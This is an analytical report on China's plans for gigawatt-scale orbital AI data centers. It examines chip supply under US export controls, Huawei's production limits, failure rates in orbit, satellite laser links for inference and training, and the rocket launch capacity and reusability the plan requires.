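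*Space-CIM* (2026) mentions that a larger chip, the Nvidia H100, has also trained a small language model in orbit. Together with the Chinese start-up's computer that lasted more than 1,000 days on a Jilin-1 satellite, this makes it very unlikely that radiation alone would defeat CASC's plan at the altitudes most Chinese projects have chosen. That conclusion does not extend to the orbits above 1,400 km that stay in sunlight all year, because the radiation dose there is higher.

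### What China can buy from the United States

At the end of 2026, a Chinese company can apply for some powerful American chips but is unlikely to receive many. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US government would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and similar or weaker chips. Officials now review each application separately.

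The rule in the Federal Register requires the exporter to certify that American customers have enough supply, that the order will not take factory capacity from them, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that the easier review appears to apply only to chips on which a 25% US import tariff has already been paid.

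On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that far more chips had been approved for export than delivered. CASC would be among the companies least likely to get a license because it also builds military missiles.

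The US government has since focused on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. In May it confirmed that sellers need a license to supply chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Tolomia, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). An interim rule of 16 November requires data centers to check whether their customers have owners in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

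Satellite builders need the chip itself, so renting never helped them. The November rule may still hurt them indirectly, because companies that lose access to chips they rent abroad will probably order more Chinese ones.

Smuggling is the remaining route. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Smugglers could easily supply enough chips for a few test satellites, but relying on them for a steady supply over many years would be a large risk for CASC.

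### Chinese chips and the queue for them

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, performs one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year.

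The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Huawei's stocks of foreign memory are running out, and half of this year's Ascend chips use a slower kind. The processors are also difficult to manufacture. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the most advanced production lines at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. According to *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's article in 钛媒体, Huawei has 43% of that capacity and its rival Cambricon 11%, which leaves less than half for everyone else.

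SMIC's older technology doesn't obviously make its chips more vulnerable to radiation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips became less sensitive with each generation until about the 5-nanometer one, and SMIC's best processes are close to that. But if chips are slower, the same work requires more of them, which gives particles more silicon to hit. Nobody is known to have published beam tests comparable to Google's for a large Ascend chip.

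Customers on the ground are already waiting for Huawei's AI chips. Orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent should bring Huawei about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In September Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The shortage is likely to worsen because demand is growing faster than supply, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

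If each Ascend chip and its share of the server used one kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data center would need a million chips, or two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. A million 950DTs would equal about 500,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China can use today.

The world's AI chips average more computing power per gigawatt than Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of those 15 million at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or up to 1.5 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt. With Ascend chips, CASC could therefore meet its target in watts and still have only about a third of the computing power that this average implies.

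China has plenty of electricity but too few AI chips, which weakens the case for orbital data centers more there than in the United States. An orbital data center saves land and grid power, but it uses just as many chips as one on the ground. Each Ascend chip sent into orbit is one that a company on the ground could have put to use within days and repaired if it broke.

The shortage won't stop experiments, which need only hundreds or thousands of chips. It could ease before 2030, because Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly and Washington could approve exports of H200s in large numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could provide before 2028 or 2029.

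### The chips on Chinese satellites

The Yunjian Muxi satellite of July 2026 is the clearest attempt to fly a Chinese AI chip of the kind used in data centers. Its computer has a graphics processor from MetaX (沐曦), one of Huawei's smaller domestic rivals. A senior vice president of the partner company Yunjian Xinxi (云尖信息) told Zhejiang Online that the mission had put a high-performance Chinese processor into space and verified its reliability there.

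The article appeared about eleven hours after launch, so the second half of that statement can only describe the mission's aim. Zhejiang Online does not give the processor's model, speed or power. The flight matters mainly because MetaX could learn which faults occur and correct them in later designs.

Much less is public about the first twelve satellites. Their AI chips are unnamed, but the fastest satellite's rated speed suggests they may be Nvidia Jetson modules, which are probably too slow to fall under the US controls on AI chips. If the satellites do use them, they show that small commercial computers survive in orbit, but not that China can supply its own.

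The new innovation center in Beijing wants chips designed for space from the start. The Beijing Municipal Government puts them first among the center's six research areas, and Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* describes them as highly reliable and heat-resistant. A chip that stayed efficient when hot would allow smaller radiators. However, a new processor usually takes several years to design and test, and production of this one would be subject to the same queue at SMIC unless its designers chose an older, slower process.

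### Losing chips without repairs

On the ground, a technician replaces a failed chip within days, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose for Suncatcher. The number needed depends on the failure rate, which nobody has measured for a large group of AI chips in space.

If a satellite fleet starts with 1,000 chips and 5% of those still working fail each year, 950 are left after one year, about 903 after two and about 774 (1,000 × 0.95⁵) after five. The fleet has then lost 23% of its chips, but an average of 88% were working over the five years.

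| Yearly failure rate | Chips left after five years | Extra chips needed to end with the full number |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 11% |
| 5% | 77% | 29% |
| 10% | 59% | 69% |

How the chips are wired together matters as much as how often they fail. If one dead chip disabled a whole eight-chip server, only about 13% of the servers would still work after five years at a 5% annual failure rate per chip. Designers therefore need to keep the other seven chips running when one fails. They also need to protect shared parts, such as the pump and the power supply, because a failure there would stop every chip that depends on them.

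Carrying 29% more chips is not always the best choice. Solar panels also lose output over time, falling to about 85% of their initial level in Turyshev's estimate. If a satellite loses chips slightly faster than its panels lose output, it never runs short of power, so an operator could accept the decline and leave out both the spare chips and the extra panels. The operator would then have to sell less computing every year or keep launching new satellites.

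### Growing old in orbit

Even a chip that never fails loses value as faster ones come out. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. A data center on the ground can install the new chips and keep its building and power supply, while the solar panels and radiators in orbit continue to power and cool the old chips they were launched with.

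The gap in performance per watt will probably be smaller than fourfold. Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's improvement to come from putting more silicon in each package, and more silicon generally draws more power. The chips on a Chinese satellite would therefore fall behind newer Chinese chips fairly slowly, but they would fall behind those in American data centers much faster, since Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

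A one-gigawatt fleet would hold a million one-kilowatt chips. If its satellites last five years, it would need about 200,000 replacement chips a year, which is 13% of Huawei's 2026 output.

### Figures that would show success

The number of silent errors is the most revealing figure an operator could publish. To find these errors, the satellite has to repeat calculations with known answers and count the wrong results. Google's tests suggest that a large, busy chip in a similar orbit would make about nine a year. If an operator reported none after a year with a chip of that size, most likely nobody had checked for them or the chip had been mostly idle.

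Operating hours are of little use unless the operator separates time under full load from time merely switched on. Testing only a few chips also leaves the failure rate uncertain. Even if five of 100 chips failed in a year, the true yearly rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, so a fleet might need a few spares or a great many. A single satellite with a dozen or so chips can show that a design works, but not how many spares a large fleet needs.

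Sustained performance would reflect both these effects and the pauses for cooling. If a satellite rated at 32 petaflops computed for 45 minutes of each 95-minute orbit and lost a tenth of that time to saving its progress and repeating failed work, it would average less than 14 petaflops. A figure for sustained performance would be most useful if it covered several months and was reported with the number of chips still working.

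## Moving data between satellites and to the ground

Laser links between satellites are already fast enough to sort pictures in orbit and to run trained AI models for people on the ground. They are much too slow to train the largest models unless the satellites fly within a few kilometers of one another.

### More pictures than the radio can carry

One observation satellite can produce about 0.1 petabyte (100,000 gigabytes) of data a day, Li Chao of Zhejiang Lab said in eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development*. Sending that data down continuously would require about 9 gigabits per second. A satellite in low orbit reaches its ground stations for only 20 to 80 minutes a day, so its link would have to run at 170 to 670 gigabits per second during those minutes.

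Li's figure looks high for a typical satellite. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to 2 terabytes a day for a high-resolution satellite, or 1 to 2% of Li's figure, and a radio speed of 220 megabits per second. At that speed, the satellite would still need 10 to 20 hours of contact a day to send everything down. In 20 to 80 minutes it could send 33 to 132 gigabytes, or roughly 2 to 13% of a day's pictures. This fits the estimate by Wang Jian, director of Zhejiang Lab, that nearly 90% of satellite data never reaches the ground (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026).

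The bottleneck varies between operators. The best observation satellites have radios that peak at several gigabits per second, according to *Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Space Agency. At 2 gigabits per second, a satellite can send 1.2 terabytes in 80 minutes, which may be a full day's pictures. But the operator has to share ground stations with many other satellites, and new stations in remote or polar regions are expensive.

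Lasers can carry much more. In January 2026, the Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026) announced a Chinese record of 120 gigabits per second, set with a ground station on the Pamir Plateau. The longest unbroken transmission lasted 108 seconds and delivered about 1.6 terabytes. Many ordinary satellites could each send down a day's pictures in one such pass, but Li's satellite would need 63 passes a day. Clouds also block the beam, and few ground stations can receive it.

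### What sending the answer saves

Suppose a satellite photographs a square 290 km on each side, in three colors and at 10 meters per pixel. The picture takes up about 2.5 gigabytes, and a 220-megabit-per-second radio needs 92 seconds to send it. A fire warning with a position, a time and an estimated size fits in one kilobyte. The satellite could add a 5-km-square cutout of the picture, so a person can check the warning, and send everything in about 0.03 seconds.

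The computing needed is modest. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a model that marks fires pixel by pixel needs an average of 362 billion operations per megabyte. At that rate, the whole picture would take about 900 trillion operations, which the fastest Three-Body satellite could do in little more than a second at its rated speed.

Li expects more than 3,000 observation satellites to produce 300 petabytes of data a day by 2032, and says processing it all would take roughly 100,000 servers. Running the fire model, 6,400 H100 chips could process that data at a tenth of their rated speed. The chips and their servers would draw about 8 megawatts. Larger models would need more power, but a gigawatt is over a hundred times that amount.

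Even a short message has to wait if the satellite is out of contact with the ground. With four to eight ground contacts a day, the average gap is three to six hours. Wildfire images sent by the old route often take days to reach firefighters, according to Science and Technology Daily. Analysis on board removes only part of that delay. To warn firefighters within minutes, a satellite that is out of contact has to pass its message to another satellite that is in contact with the ground.

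Discarding pictures also means that nobody can check them later for fires the model missed. A careful operator would send down a sample of the rejected pictures to measure how often the model is wrong.

Operators have to upload new software during the same short contacts. Li and colleagues tested a system called SateLight on one of the Beijing university's satellites, and it cut update transmission time by 57% on average.

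### How laser links work

A laser link sends data between small telescopes on two satellites by rapidly varying a beam of infrared light. The beam is narrow, so little of its power is wasted. According to a comparison cited in *Laser Inter-Satellite Links in a Starlink Constellation* (2021), a radio link carrying 2.5 gigabits per second over 5,000 km would need more than twice the power and mass of a laser link and an antenna at least 19 times as wide.

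The beam still spreads. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that light from a 10-centimeter telescope covers a circle at least 95 meters in radius after 5,000 km, so the other satellite receives less than two millionths of a watt of the 5 watts sent. Halving the distance quadruples the light received, which allows the link to carry more data.

Aiming the beam is the other difficulty. An error of 20 millionths of a radian, about a thousandth of a degree, puts the beam 100 meters off target at a distance of 5,000 km. The satellite's cooling pumps and rotating solar panels make it shake, so the terminal has to correct its aim continuously.

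Sunlight can also blind the receiver. Weiss and colleagues assume that a link shuts down whenever it points within 30 degrees of the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit the Sun stays well to one side, so links between satellites in the same orbit should rarely have this problem.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites have lasers that reach 200 gigabits per second, and the company's next design specifies 400, according to *AsterMind V1* (2026). In China, *星间链路技术发展与标准化研究* proposes five standard classes of laser terminal, the fastest of which carries 100 gigabits per second.

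### Reaching users on the ground

A computing satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is out of sight of most users most of the time. *AstraLLM* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore routes requests through a separate network of communication satellites. A request goes up to a Starlink satellite, then passes by laser between relay satellites to a ring of computing satellites. CASC would need a Chinese network that could do the same, and the satellite internet constellation in the national plan is the obvious candidate.

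The signal delay between the satellites and the ground is tolerable for conversation. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculates a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and 80 milliseconds for a user 10,000 km to the side. A relay in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, would take about 520 milliseconds. These figures include only the signal's travel time. At 80 milliseconds a call, an AI agent that called a program on the ground 100 times in a row would wait a total of 8 seconds.

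Text needs very little capacity. If each user receives 100 tokens a second at about four bytes each, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can serve about 30 million users at once, before overhead. The same link could carry high-definition video at 5 megabits per second to 20,000 viewers.

In a trial by ADA Space and China Telecom's AI institute, a computing satellite rebuilt high-definition video from a compact stream of tokens and sent the video to the ground, 科创板日报 reported on 2 December 2026. Sending tokens to the satellite probably saves uplink capacity, but the downlink still carries the full video. A computer on the ground could instead rebuild the video from the same tokens, which would save capacity in both directions.

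### Running a finished model across satellites

Inference needs the least traffic when the whole model fits on one satellite. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, treats a 100-kilowatt satellite as equivalent to one rack of AI servers on the ground. Van Berkel finds the prospects for inference promising if each satellite answers its own users.

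Operators on the ground often split the work of answering a prompt between two groups of chips to use the chips better. One group processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache, and the other uses the cache to generate the answer. Troch and colleagues calculated what happens if the two groups are on different satellites. In their example, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt is 12.6 gigabytes, which takes about one second to move at 100 gigabits per second and about an eighth of a second at 800. Across their examples, the transfer makes up 24 to 31% of the wait for the first word at the lower speed and 4 to 6% at the higher. A distance of 1,000 km adds only 3 milliseconds.

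The model can also be divided more finely by splitting every layer between satellites, which then exchange results twice per layer for each token. With a 94-layer model and satellites 100 km apart, the travel time of light alone adds 63 milliseconds per token and limits each user to about 16 tokens a second. To reach 100 tokens a second while spending a tenth of the time on communication, the satellites have to be within 1 to 3 km of each other. Lasers with higher data rates can't shorten this delay, because it comes from the speed of light.

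Congestion may be a bigger problem than delay. Lin and colleagues point out that a satellite moves about 800 km while a user reads an answer and types the next question. The conversation's cache is then on the wrong satellite, and the system has to move the cache, send the question to that satellite or process the conversation again. In a simulation with simple scheduling, transfers through the busiest laser waited 730 milliseconds on average. When the scheduler accounted for how much each transfer delays others, the average wait on every laser fell below 8 milliseconds.

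Wang and colleagues simulated a complete service with 320 computing satellites, each as powerful as a rack of servers, and 640 relay satellites. The computing satellites would draw 120 kilowatts each, or about 38 megawatts in total. In the simulation, the links did not prevent the service from working, and with 5 million people using it at once, most received text fast enough for a conversation. These speeds are optimistic because they were calculated only from how fast the chips do arithmetic, while memory usually limits how fast an answer is written.

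### Why training is different

During training, many copies of a model each process a different part of the data. After every step, the copies have to combine their updates, which are the changes to the parameters that each copy has calculated. The table shows how long one full set of updates, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes to cross a single link.

| Link speed | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
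|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.3 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 800 gigabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 terabits per second | 0.013 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

A large training run may take a million steps. At 160 seconds each, the exchanges alone would take five years, and at 1.6 seconds they would take 19 days. The usual methods send each update nearly twice, which nearly doubles these times. Spreading one copy of the model over several satellites would shorten the exchange, but those satellites would have to swap intermediate results constantly.

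Van Berkel compares the networks of two one-gigawatt data centers, one with 8,000 racks on the ground and one with 8,000 satellites in formation. Each rack has 72 connections of 800 gigabits per second, while each satellite has four or six laser links of 100 gigabits per second. If half the machines send data to the other half, the ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes per second. The satellite network can carry 2.25 terabytes per second if the satellites form a flat grid and 10 if they form a cube. Van Berkel estimates that training a trillion-parameter model would be 100 to 1,000 times slower in orbit than on the ground.

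That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the copies process only about a million tokens between exchanges. Developers have used more than ten million for large models, which would narrow the gap about tenfold but still leave orbit far behind.

### Formations, platforms and fewer exchanges

Google's solution is to fly the satellites close together, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart in its 81-satellite Suncatcher formation. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, so the formation changes shape twice per orbit without the satellites using their engines. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that correcting for Earth's uneven gravity would take a modest velocity change of less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer a satellite is from the formation's center.

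At such distances, enough light arrives to use the equipment found in ground data centers, which sends many colors through one beam. Twenty-four channels of 400 gigabits per second each would give 9.6 terabits per second, about a hundred times as much as a typical commercial satellite laser. Google has shown 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a laboratory. The beam has to be aimed more precisely than over long distances, to about 5 millimeters at 5 km, but Google's researchers say existing terminals can do this. Radio might also work over a few hundred meters, and its wider beam is easier to aim. Troch and colleagues cite a ground test that reached 221 gigabits per second over 500 meters.

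By van Berkel's formula, a flat grid of 8,000 satellites would reach about half the speed of a ground data center if it had both 10-terabit links and ten million tokens per step, not counting the extra delays of a large grid. Training a leading model takes tens of megawatts, so it would need a larger formation than Google's 81 satellites, which would draw 8 megawatts at 100 kilowatts each. But a formation of 8,000 at the same spacing would be about 20 km across, with at least 32,000 laser beams to steer and a risk that debris from one collision would hit neighboring satellites.

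A single large platform avoids the aiming problem. Gaalema and colleagues connect neighboring panels with half a meter of copper cable at 800 gigabits per second. Google's researchers object that platforms too large for one rocket need assembly in orbit, weigh more and have more trouble avoiding debris.

Engineers can also change the training method so that satellites exchange data less often. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) surveys approaches such as federated learning, in which each satellite trains its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are combined. If satellites exchanged updates every 500 steps, a million-step run would need 2,000 exchanges. At 160 seconds each, these would take less than four days in total. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse, and each satellite or tight group has to be powerful enough to train a whole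 copy. Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to frequent exchange. That is a fair judgment today for the largest models, but smaller ones could probably be trained with far fewer exchanges.

### What the Chinese satellites have shown

Six of the first twelve Three-Body satellites have linked up, and three have shared a water-mapping task. *China launched AI data processing directly in orbit* gives the speed of their laser links as 100 gigabits per second, but Zhejiang Lab is not known to have published a measured rate. The water-mapping test doesn't confirm that speed, because a much slower link could have carried the data.

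ADA Space is testing lasers on its eight October satellites to link them with the ground as well as with one another, according to 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026). Deng reported that two more satellites on the same rocket, from the company Lanta Intelligent, are also for laser experiments.

The first results, from November, concern training. 钛媒体 reported that the 45-minute run updated all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model and that the model's error fell steadily. ADA Space has therefore shown that a satellite can carry out every step of training. According to the same report, a single run on Google's first prototype, launched in October, is limited to about 15 minutes.

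The amount of training was tiny. At 40% of its rated 32 petaflops, the satellite would have processed about 180 million tokens in 45 minutes. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take this satellite 17 years of continuous running. The run is also weak evidence of how well the links work, because training a model of this size takes roughly 500 gigabytes of memory, which a satellite with the computing power of 16 H100 chips could plausibly hold by itself. A better test of the network would be to have two satellites train one model together for several orbits and to publish how much data they exchanged.

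ADA Space plans to start with inference. Before 2030 it intends only to test its very large training satellites in orbit, according to 温 (2026), in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用*.

### Which work suits which link

CASC could build a gigawatt of separate inference satellites using lasers like those Starlink already uses. To train leading models in orbit, it would need links about a hundred times as fast as China's proposed standard and satellite formations much larger than any flown so far.

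| Link | Work that suits it |
|---|---|
| Radio to the ground, 0.2 to a few gigabits per second, for minutes at a time | Warnings, measurements and small cutouts of pictures |
| Laser to the ground, about 100 gigabits per second in clear weather | Complete sets of pictures from ordinary observation satellites |
| 100 gigabits per second between distant satellites | Models that fit on one satellite; shared picture analysis; training with rare exchanges |
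| 400 to 800 gigabits per second, up to about 1,000 km | Moving conversations between satellites; reading prompts on one and writing answers on another |
| 800 gigabits per second, within about 1 km | Splitting the layers of one large model; training models of a few billion parameters |
| 10 terabits per second, within a few kilometers | Training large models, if the formation has enough satellites |

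## How much must be launched, and on which rockets

A gigawatt of computing satellites would weigh between 10,000 and 60,000 tonnes, and China would need hundreds or thousands of large rockets to put them in orbit. China launched 93 rockets of all sizes in 2025. Chinese companies landed their first reusable boosters in the summer of 2026, but none is publicly known to have flown again by early December.

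### How heavy a gigawatt is

Engineers compare designs by their specific power, which here means the watts that reach the computers for each kilogram of satellite. A 5-tonne satellite that supplies 100 kilowatts to its chips would have a specific power of 20 watts per kilogram, or 20 kilowatts per tonne. Supplying a gigawatt would take 50,000 tonnes of such satellites.

The most optimistic widely used figure comes from Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* quotes his October 2025 remark about satellites generating 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton. At that rate, a gigawatt would require 10,000 tonnes. Turyshev's engineering study gives 17 to 29 kilowatts per tonne, or 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes for a gigawatt.

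In Turyshev's base case, the solar arrays, batteries and radiators weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. That excludes the structure, engines, fuel, shielding and computer housings. One example has 20 computing satellites of 100 kilowatts each in a dawn-dusk orbit, plus four satellites to handle traffic with the ground. Each computing satellite weighs about 4.4 tonnes, and the total for the system is 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

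Musk's figure would require lighter parts than Turyshev considers. The lightest solar arrays in the study produce 165 watts per kilogram. To cover the losses and panel degradation that Turyshev allows for, a gigawatt of computing needs 1.69 gigawatts of new panels, which would weigh just over 10,000 tonnes. The arrays alone would use up Musk's whole allowance, and the lightest radiators would add another 5,000 tonnes. SpaceX may well build lighter arrays than today's, but it would have to lighten nearly every heavy part at once.

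SpaceX's existing satellites provide a rough check. Van Berkel estimates from panel area that the first Starlink satellites, at 300 kilograms, produced 10 kilowatts and that the later V2 Mini, at 800 kilograms, produces 40. The V2 Mini therefore produces 50 kilowatts of solar power per tonne. With Turyshev's allowances, that would support about 30 kilowatts of computing per tonne, close to the light end of the study's range. That may be too high, because van Berkel assumes that the cells convert 30% of sunlight into electricity.

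The table turns these figures into flights, using the two rocket sizes that CASC wants to develop.

| Specific power | Basis | Weight of a gigawatt | Flights at 20 tonnes | Flights at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW per tonne | Musk's figure | 10,000 tonnes | 500 | 100 |
| 30 kW per tonne | Starlink V2 Mini, after allowances | 33,000 tonnes | 1,700 | 330 |
| 20 kW per tonne | Turyshev's dawn-dusk example, rounded | 50,000 tonnes | 2,500 | 500 |

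### What a dawn-dusk orbit takes away

Rocket makers usually quote the payload for a low orbit reached by flying east, because the Earth's rotation then helps. At the latitude of Hainan, China's southernmost launch site, the ground moves east at about 440 meters per second. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit has to pass over the poles and move slightly westward, so the rocket must cancel that eastward speed instead of using it.

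The rocket also needs roughly 800 meters per second more to reach a dawn-dusk orbit at 700 km than an eastward orbit at 200 km. A rocket that can lift 20 tonnes to the lower orbit, with an upper stage that weighs 5 tonnes empty and burns kerosene or methane, would carry only about 15 tonnes to the dawn-dusk orbit. At 15 tonnes a flight, a gigawatt would take about 670 launches at Musk's figure and 3,300 at 20 kilowatts per tonne. A 100-tonne rocket that lost the same share of its payload would need about 130 to 670 launches.

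Landing the booster reduces the payload further, because the booster has to keep some fuel for the descent. CASC's Long March 10B can lift 16 tonnes to low orbit when the booster returns, which suggests about 12 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit. It could carry only two of Turyshev's 4.4-tonne satellites, leaving about 3 tonnes of capacity unused. To avoid this, CASC would have to design the satellite and the rocket together. It would also have to fold hundreds of square meters of panels into the rocket's nose.

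After completing the gigawatt, CASC would have to keep launching replacement satellites for as long as the data center operates. If satellites last five years, it would have to replace a fifth of them every year, which would take 130 to 670 launches a year at 15 tonnes a flight.

### How often China launches now

China made 93 launches in 2025, a national record, according to Particle News. It made 44 in the first half of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, carrying 223 satellites, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026). By the end of September, the year's total had reached 70, up 19% from a year earlier.

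The September figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026), which credits all 70 launches to the commercial sector. That is almost certainly a mistake, because commercial missions made up only 68% of the 44 launches in the first half. 2026 will end with about 93 launches again if the last quarter continues at the average pace so far, or about 110 if the year keeps its 19% lead over 2025.

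China can launch much faster for short periods. In September it completed six orbital launches in six days, using six different types of rocket (Deng, 2026, *Kinetica-1 successfully launches 9 satellites as China completes 6 orbital launches*). One launch a day would be a good rate for a gigawatt programme, but some of those rockets, such as Kuaizhou-11 and Kinetica-1, lift only about 2 tonnes or less. Using so many types also makes it harder for any one factory to mass-produce rockets.

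SpaceX, the most productive launch company, launched 12 to 16 Falcon 9 rockets a month in 2025, according to van Berkel. If each had carried 20 tonnes, the total for the year would have been about 3,400 tonnes. At that rate, SpaceX would need about three years to launch 10,000 tonnes and about fifteen to launch 50,000.

### Which Chinese rockets can land

A rocket's first stage, or booster, contains most of its engines. If boosters can land and fly again, factories have to build far fewer engines. When CASC announced its gigawatt plan in January 2026, CTV News described the failure to complete a reusable rocket test as Beijing's key bottleneck. Two Chinese companies have since brought a booster down intact.

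| Rocket and maker | Flights | Landing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Long March 10B, CASC | 10 July 2026: reached orbit | A net at sea caught the booster |
| Zhuque-3, LandSpace | 3 December 2025 and 19 August 2026: both reached orbit | The first booster crashed; the second landed but fell over hours later |
| Long March 12A, CASC | 23 December 2025: reached orbit | The landing failed |
| Long March 12B, CASC | 1 June 2026: reached orbit | None |
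| Tianlong-3, Space Pioneer | 3 April 2026: failed | None |

The Long March 10B is the most promising of these for CASC. On its first flight, the booster coasted, braked with its engines, and dropped onto a ship, where its hooks caught a net of cables. Xinhua's *China achieves first-ever controlled rocket recovery in Long March-10B maiden flight* (2026) quotes CASC engineer Chen Muye as saying that the net saves weight on the rocket and tolerates larger landing errors. The booster doesn't need heavy landing legs, so the rocket can carry more payload.

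The ship that carries the net is 144 meters long and displaces 25,000 tonnes, and each recovery also needs tugs, guard vessels and a port, according to 虎嗅's *第一已经没了，朱雀三号和长十二甲为何还要再战？* (2026). If one trip took a week, a single ship could serve 52 flights a year. At 12 tonnes each, those flights would carry about 620 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit, enough for 62 megawatts of computing at Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 12 megawatts at 20 kilowatts per tonne. CASC would need a fleet of such ships, or landings on solid ground, to get near a gigawatt.

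*China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (Billings, 2026) placed China beside SpaceX and Blue Origin as the only organisations to develop and operate such reusable rockets, but "operate" overstates the record of a booster that had flown once. CASC planned to refly it by the end of 2026, according to *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch* (Wall, 2026). That flight would matter more than the catch, because engineers learn how much repair a booster needs only when they prepare it to fly again.

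LandSpace, a private company, uses landing legs on its Zhuque-3 rocket. On the first landing attempt, the booster relit its engine about 3.3 km above the ground, but the fuel burned abnormally and it crashed near the edge of the pad, according to Global Times' *Zhuque-3 chief commander reveals cause of Y1 rocket's failed recovery* (2026). LandSpace landed the booster on the second attempt, becoming the first commercial Chinese company to land the booster of an orbital rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *LandSpace becomes first commercial Chinese company to land an orbital-class booster* (2026).

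The second booster stood for at least four hours before it toppled. *Zhuque-3 Booster Damaged After First Successful Landing* (Jack C., 2026) describes small fires around its base and legs that appeared to weaken, and says that only selected parts might fly again. LandSpace has shown that it can do the harder part, guiding a booster to a pad, but it still has to keep the booster in good condition afterwards.

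The other rockets are further behind. After the first landing failures, Wicho (2025), in *Fallan los intentos de recuperación de las primeras etapas*, expected Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A to fly again in spring 2026. Zhuque-3 flew in August. At the start of that month, Long March 12A had not flown again, and CASC had not explained why its landing failed. The Long March 12B carried internet satellites for a customer on its first flight and did not try to land, according to Space Daily's *In June 2026, China rolled its brand-new Long March 12B* (2026).

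Tianlong-3 can carry 22 tonnes to low orbit, the most of any of the private rockets with a published payload. On its first flight, vented liquid oxygen was drawn towards the rocket's base, where it made the engines' exhaust burn again. The heat deformed the shielding and started a fire in the engine compartment, Science and Technology Daily reported. The second stage separated too low and lost control 189.5 seconds after liftoff.

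Space Pioneer (天兵科技) changed the shielding and turned the oxygen vent sideways, then tested the new design in an engine firing of about 200 seconds. A second rocket was ready by September for a flight in the last quarter of 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *天龙三号官宣“归零”* (2026). The company's engineers said that ground tests could not fully reproduce how the rocket's systems affect one another in flight. CASC should expect similar unforeseen problems with any new rocket it builds to launch the planned gigawatt of data centers.

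SpaceNews reported in February that CASC's two longer-term goals are reusable rockets that can lift 20 and 100 tonnes to low orbit. The Long March 10B already comes close to the 20-tonne goal. According to SpaceNews, the larger rocket is probably the Long March 9, which has not flown. A rocket of that size would cut the number of launches to a fifth, but it would have to enter service well before 2030 to make much difference to the plan. If it flew ten times in its first year, it would carry about 750 tonnes to a dawn-dusk orbit, enough for between 1.5 and 7.5% of a gigawatt.

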